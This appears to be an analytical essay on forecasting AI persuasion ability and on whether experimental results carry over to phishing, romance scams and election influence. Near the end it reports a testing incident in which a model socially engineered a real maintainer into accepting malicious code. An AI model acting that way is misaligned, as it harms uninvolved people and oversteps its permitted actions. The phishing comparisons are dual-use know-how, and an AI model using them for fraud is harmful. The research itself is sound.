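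The 2025 AI Digest survey asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a model whose persuasion risk before safeguards was high or critical. At the time, OpenAI rated this risk as low, medium, high or critical, and it had rated o1-preview medium. Epoch AI reports a median answer of 40%. Small groups on Metaculus gave similar answers. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) shows 52% from 11 forecasters, and 10 forecasters answering for a Harvard student group in February 2025 put it at 41%.

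In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Binksmith and colleagues therefore ruled that the question would resolve as ambiguous, so no one can say whether 40% was a good forecast. The Metaculus estimate later fell to 15%, probably because forecasters no longer expected OpenAI to publish a rating, rather than because they expected the models to be less persuasive.

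Even if OpenAI had kept the category, the question would have been a poor measure of persuasive ability, because respondents had to predict OpenAI's tests and its willingness to announce that a product was dangerous, as well as the models' ability. A question about a specified experiment, such as whether a model would shift attitudes more than champion debaters in a trial with 1,000 conversations on each side, would have depended much less on one company's decisions.

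### An extrapolation from early 2025

In February 2025, the obvious data for forecasting when models would pass human experts at persuasion were OpenAI's percentile scores for r/ChangeMyView arguments. GPT-3.5 scored 38%, o1-mini 77% and o1 in the high 80s. OpenAI said it would regard a score above 95% as clearly superhuman.

A champion debater is better than 95% of people, so a forecast about experts needs a higher threshold. The 2026 contest gives a rough idea of where it should be. The best tenth of crowd workers scored 2.5 points more than random ones. If the tournament had picked them perfectly from a normal distribution, they would be about 1.75 standard deviations above average, which makes one standard deviation 1.4 points. The elite debaters were 3.6 points above the random crowd workers, or about 2.5 standard deviations, which is around the 99th percentile. The table takes o1's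 score as 88% and joins it, or o1-mini's, to GPT-3.5's:

| Later score | Curve | Reaches 95% | Reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 88% in December 2024 | Straight line | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| o1, 88% in December 2024 | Logistic | September 2025 | January 2027 |
| o1-mini, 77% in September 2024 | Straight line | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| o1-mini, 77% in September 2024 | Logistic | July 2026 | April 2028 |

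The extrapolated dates for reaching expert level span almost three years. The real contest, in November 2025, came after both straight-line dates and before both logistic ones. The logistic curve, usually the better choice for a percentage, gave a date more than a year too late with either model. There were too few scores to check the shape of the curve, and switching between two models released only three months apart moves the logistic date by 15 months.

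Those scores also come from a different task. Raters compared written arguments by a model with those of people who post on a forum, while the debaters faced models in live conversation. A model's speed gives it no advantage when raters read finished texts. In early 2025, nobody had measured how far elite debaters could shift attitudes in a typed chat, so a forecaster would also have had to guess where the 99% threshold lay.

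Extrapolating from model size has a different problem, which is that the same study supports two conflicting forecasts. In the 2024 study of written messages by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a model with 38 billion parameters shifted attitudes by 5.8 points, and each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size added 1.26 points. By that formula, a model would need about 280 billion parameters, 7.3 times as many, to match the elite debaters' 8.3 points. Llama 3.1 405B was larger than that, so a forecaster using the formula would have concluded that models passed the debaters in 2024. But the researchers also argued that persuasiveness was close to a ceiling, and a forecaster who accepted that would have concluded that larger models might never pass the debaters.

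Neither answer accounted for the change from written messages to conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. Applying that increase to the average 2024 model's 5.8 points gives 8.2, almost exactly the debaters' level. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different countries, issues and models. Still, it suggests that switching to conversation could have increased persuasion as much as making the model seven times larger. The experiments that measured this gain didn't begin until December 2024 and were published later in 2025.

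### What was foreseeable

It was easy to forecast that models would catch up with ordinary people at persuasion. Anthropic had tested three generations of Claude with the same method and found each more persuasive than the last. The newest, Claude 3 Opus, was statistically level with human writers, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted that the next generation would pass them. By early 2025, OpenAI's scores and the GPT-4 debates, which had been circulating as a preprint, supported the same prediction. A forecast that a model would beat ordinary people who were paid to persuade would have come true within months, when Liu and colleagues published their quiz experiment.

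It would have been harder to foresee how soon models would then pass experts, because that depended on how much better experts are than everyone else. On tests such as FrontierMath, most people would score close to zero and a specialist far more. The gap is narrow in persuasion, where elite debaters beat random crowd workers by only 3.6 points, and coaching widens it to 5.0. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 added 3.5 points, nearly the whole gap without coaching. At that pace, a model would go from the level of a crowd worker to that of an elite debater in eight months. With growth in computing power alone, which adds about 1.1 points a year, it would take more than three years.

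A forecaster who suspected that the range was narrow could have said in early 2025 that models would probably pass experts within a few years of passing ordinary people, and perhaps much sooner. That forecast is vague, but it is better supported than any of the dates in the table. The assumption that the range is narrow can also be tested without an AI model, by measuring how persuasive debaters are.

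Running the contest earlier would have been the most informative step. Hackenburg and colleagues spent about £25,000 on the elite debaters' research time, bonuses and prizes, not counting hourly pay for the conversations or the cost of participants and staff. A similar trial in early 2025, using the GPT-4o of the time, would have shown how far models were from expert level, or perhaps that they had already reached it.

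## Do the laboratory results carry over to fraud and influence in the world?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were better than elite debaters at changing minds, but they paid every listener to take part, whereas the targets of fraud and political campaigns haven't agreed to participate. Someone who attempts social engineering (deceiving or manipulating people into revealing information, sending money or granting access) has to get a message past spam filters, catch a busy person's attention and win that person's trust. Even then, a procedure such as requiring a second signature on large payments may stop the attempt. Persuasion experiments leave out most of these obstacles, so an accurate forecast of attitude shift could still be a poor forecast of fraud or influence.

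### Four rates multiplied together

Success depends on four rates. Reach is the share of targets who see the message, and engagement is the share of those who respond. Persuasion is the share of respondents whom the sender convinces, and action is the share of convinced people who then do what the sender wants. The overall success rate is the product of all four. The rates in this table are invented but plausible, for a campaign that sends a message to one million people:

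| Invented scenario | Reach | Engagement | Persuasion | Action | People who act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 50% | 2% | 10% | 20% | 200 |
| Persuasion doubles | 50% | 2% | 20% | 20% | 400 |
| Engagement rises tenfold | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 2,000 |
| A better filter cuts reach | 5% | 2% | 10% | 20% | 20 |

Doubling the persuasion rate adds 200 people, or 0.02% of those targeted. In the expert contest, AI shifted attitudes just over one and a half times as far as elite debaters did. If that full advantage carried over to the persuasion rate, the number of people persuaded would rise from 200 to about 310.

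Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI conversations cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI makes the conversation itself very cheap, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half, presumably because reaching voters costs as much as before.

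The same four rates could make a fraud very profitable even if a political campaign with those rates failed, because whether a small total matters depends on the goal. Two hundred votes out of a million rarely decide an election, but 200 people who each lose £5,000 lose £1 million between them.

### AI against experts at phishing

Phishing emails are meant to get the recipient to click a link or give away a password, and spear phishing emails are tailored to the recipient. In phishing trials, researchers mostly count clicks and don't measure what happens afterward.

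*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of email on 101 university volunteers in late 2024. The click rate was 12% for a control email resembling ordinary spam and 54% for an email written by human experts. Emails written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got 54%, or 56% when a person could correct them. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between AI and experts is about ±28 percentage points, so either could be much more effective than the other despite the equal click rates.

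The experts were also at a disadvantage. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), they wrote one email for all the recipients in their group, while the AI tailored each email to its recipient.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. A senior phishing researcher wrote 100 tailored emails, with seven minutes per person for research and writing and the same information as the AI. Recipients clicked on 24.2% of the 99 that were delivered, compared with 10.4% of the emails that AI tailored and about 4% of generic ones. (The paper gives 10.0% for tailored AI emails because it counts all emails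 sent, not just those delivered.) The researcher's sample was small, but even the low end of the 95% interval for the researcher's click rate, about 16%, is well above the AI's rate.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. Part of that increase comes from differences between the staff who received each type of email. Only staff with public information online could get a tailored email, and most of the generic emails went to staff without any. Among staff with such information, generic emails had a click rate of roughly 6%, so personalisation less than doubled the rate.

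Real attacks might succeed more or less often than the ones in this exercise. The university let every email through its spam filter, which raised the number of clicks, but it had also warned staff that an exercise was coming. The AI emails came from open models with little tuning, so a stronger model might have closed some of the gap with the human researcher.

Czybik and colleagues also describe an earlier trial with GPT-4, which makes three comparisons between AI and experts:

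| Model and date | People in the trial | Clicks on AI emails | Clicks on expert emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 112 | Up to 44% | Up to 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, late 2024 | 101 | 54% | 54% |
| Several open models, published 2026 | 7,741 | 10.4% | 24.2% |

The click rate for AI's phishing emails was 56% of the rate for the experts' emails, then 100%, then 43%. These figures don't form a trend, because the models, the recipients and the experts' effort all changed. They also don't show the lead that AI has in conversation. One likely reason is that AI won the expert contest by supplying a lot of information quickly, and a phishing email is only a few sentences long.

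But AI can make up for lower quality with volume. The researcher spent almost 12 hours on 100 emails and got 24 clicks. The AI emails cost about three cents each and got 330 clicks.

### A week of friendly messages

Some frauds rely on weeks of conversation, which should suit AI better than writing a single email does. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend people online and then steer them into fake investments. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the friendship stage with 22 volunteers. Each volunteer exchanged messages with two partners for a week, without knowing that one was an AI system. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% of requests from the AI system succeeded, compared with 18% of those from human partners, and volunteers also reported more trust in the AI (*p* = 0.007).

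In a group of 22, those percentages represent ten people and four people. The AI and human partners recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff with six hours' training. Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better than the staff did. The volunteers had agreed to chat with both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment did not test reach or most of engagement. It is good evidence that AI can pass as a friend for a week with someone who is willing to talk, but weak evidence about how much better AI would be than a criminal.

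### Laboratory wins, few visible effects

Linch, writing for the research group Forethought in October 2026, places current AI systems between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly than debate, to include building relationships, capturing attention, deceiving people and influencing whole populations. A model that beats champion debaters at typed argument can still be mediocre at most of these. Linch also gives more weight to a general impression that AI persuasion has had little effect in the world than to the experiments, which are still few, and is moderately uncertain about the estimate.

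Tadepalli goes further and finds no sign of mass persuasion. In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli argues that persuasion is easier in experiments because participants volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

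The polls are weaker evidence than the reply rate. There is little reason to expect an advertisement made with AI to work like a conversation. Chatbots could also have been very persuasive without a detectable effect on the polls. If a million voters were targeted, a 1.7% reply rate would produce 17,000 conversations. If those conversations were as persuasive as the best experiments suggest, shifting answers to a yes-or-no question by about 21 percentage points, about 3,600 people would change their answer. That is 0.36% of the voters targeted, far too few for a poll to detect.

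The main evidence on the other side comes from experiments published in *Nature*, in which AI models argued for a leading candidate in conversations with people in the United States, Canada and Poland before their national elections in 2024 and 2025. According to Tadepalli, the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well as attitudes. These studies are good evidence that AI can persuade people on topics they care about. But the researchers arranged the conversations, so the results apply to the persuasion and action steps and don't show how many voters would have started talking to an AI themselves.

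The Zurich researchers' covert experiment on Reddit came closer to ordinary life, but it targeted people who had invited others to change their minds, which makes engagement unusually easy. The result also can't be checked. *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* from Asimov's Addendum (2025) reports that Reddit threatened legal action and that the university said it would not publish the findings.

### Persuasion by a chatbot people already use

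A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, and could use the chatbot to push a political view on people who came for help with something else. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

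Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were equally large, the standard error would be about 0.04 before adjusting for people's earlier views, so the true stealth effect could well be zero. Even the top of the plausible range, about 0.12, would be only a third of the open conversation's effect.

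This is the best direct evidence that laboratory results overstate political influence, because the same experiment measured both kinds of persuasion. But it covers only one policy, and a chatbot could argue more often about a subject that people raise every day. Even a very small effect could matter at a large scale, since one percentage point of 100 million users is a million people.

### Weak effects, low use or poor detection?

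Evidence from politics is missing partly because only a few campaigns tried chatbots in the midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes these campaigns as using AI texting to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

Criminals seem to use AI heavily. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people with inside knowledge of scam operations from late 2024 onwards, and all of them described AI as part of daily work. Human operators mostly used it to write and translate. None of the interviewees reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish, partly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models. Heavy use doesn't show that AI makes scams more successful, since gangs would also adopt it to save time or reach victims in more languages.

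AI-driven fraud could more easily go undetected than AI influence on elections. Gressel and colleagues found that three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations in their study. Victims may also never learn whether a person or a model wrote the messages. In politics, a large shift in opinion would show up in polls and results even if nobody knew the cause, though a small one could easily go unnoticed.

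Influence operations fall in between. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones. The report also dates from 2024, before most of the models that beat the debaters were released.

AISI lists more recent reports, including some of state-linked workers using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to expand recruitment. AISI notes that these examples don't show how effective AI influence is. A successful job application proves that the deception can work, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many applications failed.

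The same caution applies to an incident in AISI's testing in July 2026, when a model used social engineering to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* found unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. That figure measures how often agents behaved this way, not how often they succeeded.

For mass politics, the most likely explanation is that low engagement weakens the effects, as both Kalla's experiment and the campaign's reply rate suggest. For fraud, the evidence doesn't favour any of the three explanations. Criminals are using AI and people are losing money, but nobody has measured how much of the loss would have happened without AI.

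### What could be counted every year

Several organisations already hold figures that would turn into useful trends if they published them regularly and in the same form:

| Quantity | Who would have to publish it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent messages that filters stop | Email and messaging companies | They can't count the messages they miss |
| Click rates in staff phishing exercises | Employers, universities and training firms | Staff learn from each exercise |
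| Reply rates to political chatbots | Campaigns and their suppliers | Successful campaigns are more likely to publish |
| Audience reached by influence operations | AI developers and social media companies | Only detected operations count |
| Number of frauds and money lost | Banks and police | Victims often don't report, or don't know that AI was involved |

Phishing exercises are the easiest place to start, because many employers already run them. The university in Czybik and colleagues' trial had recorded click rates of 5.3% and 7.0% in two exercises in 2024, and a similar template got 4.1% in the later trial. The rate may have been lower because staff had become more careful or because more of them were on holiday. A better series would send the same template every year and, as in persuasion trials, retest an old model alongside each new one. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take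 about 3,800 recipients per group, which a large employer or several small ones could provide.

Campaigns could measure persuasion and action cheaply by waiting for voters to reply to a text and then randomly deciding who gets a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot raises turnout by 5 percentage points (an invented figure) among voters who reply. If only 1.7% reply, the effect on everyone the campaign texts is less than 0.1 points, and detecting it would take more than five million voters in each group. If the campaign randomises only the voters who reply, about 1,600 per group are enough. American voter records show who voted, so the campaign would not have to rely on what people said they would do.
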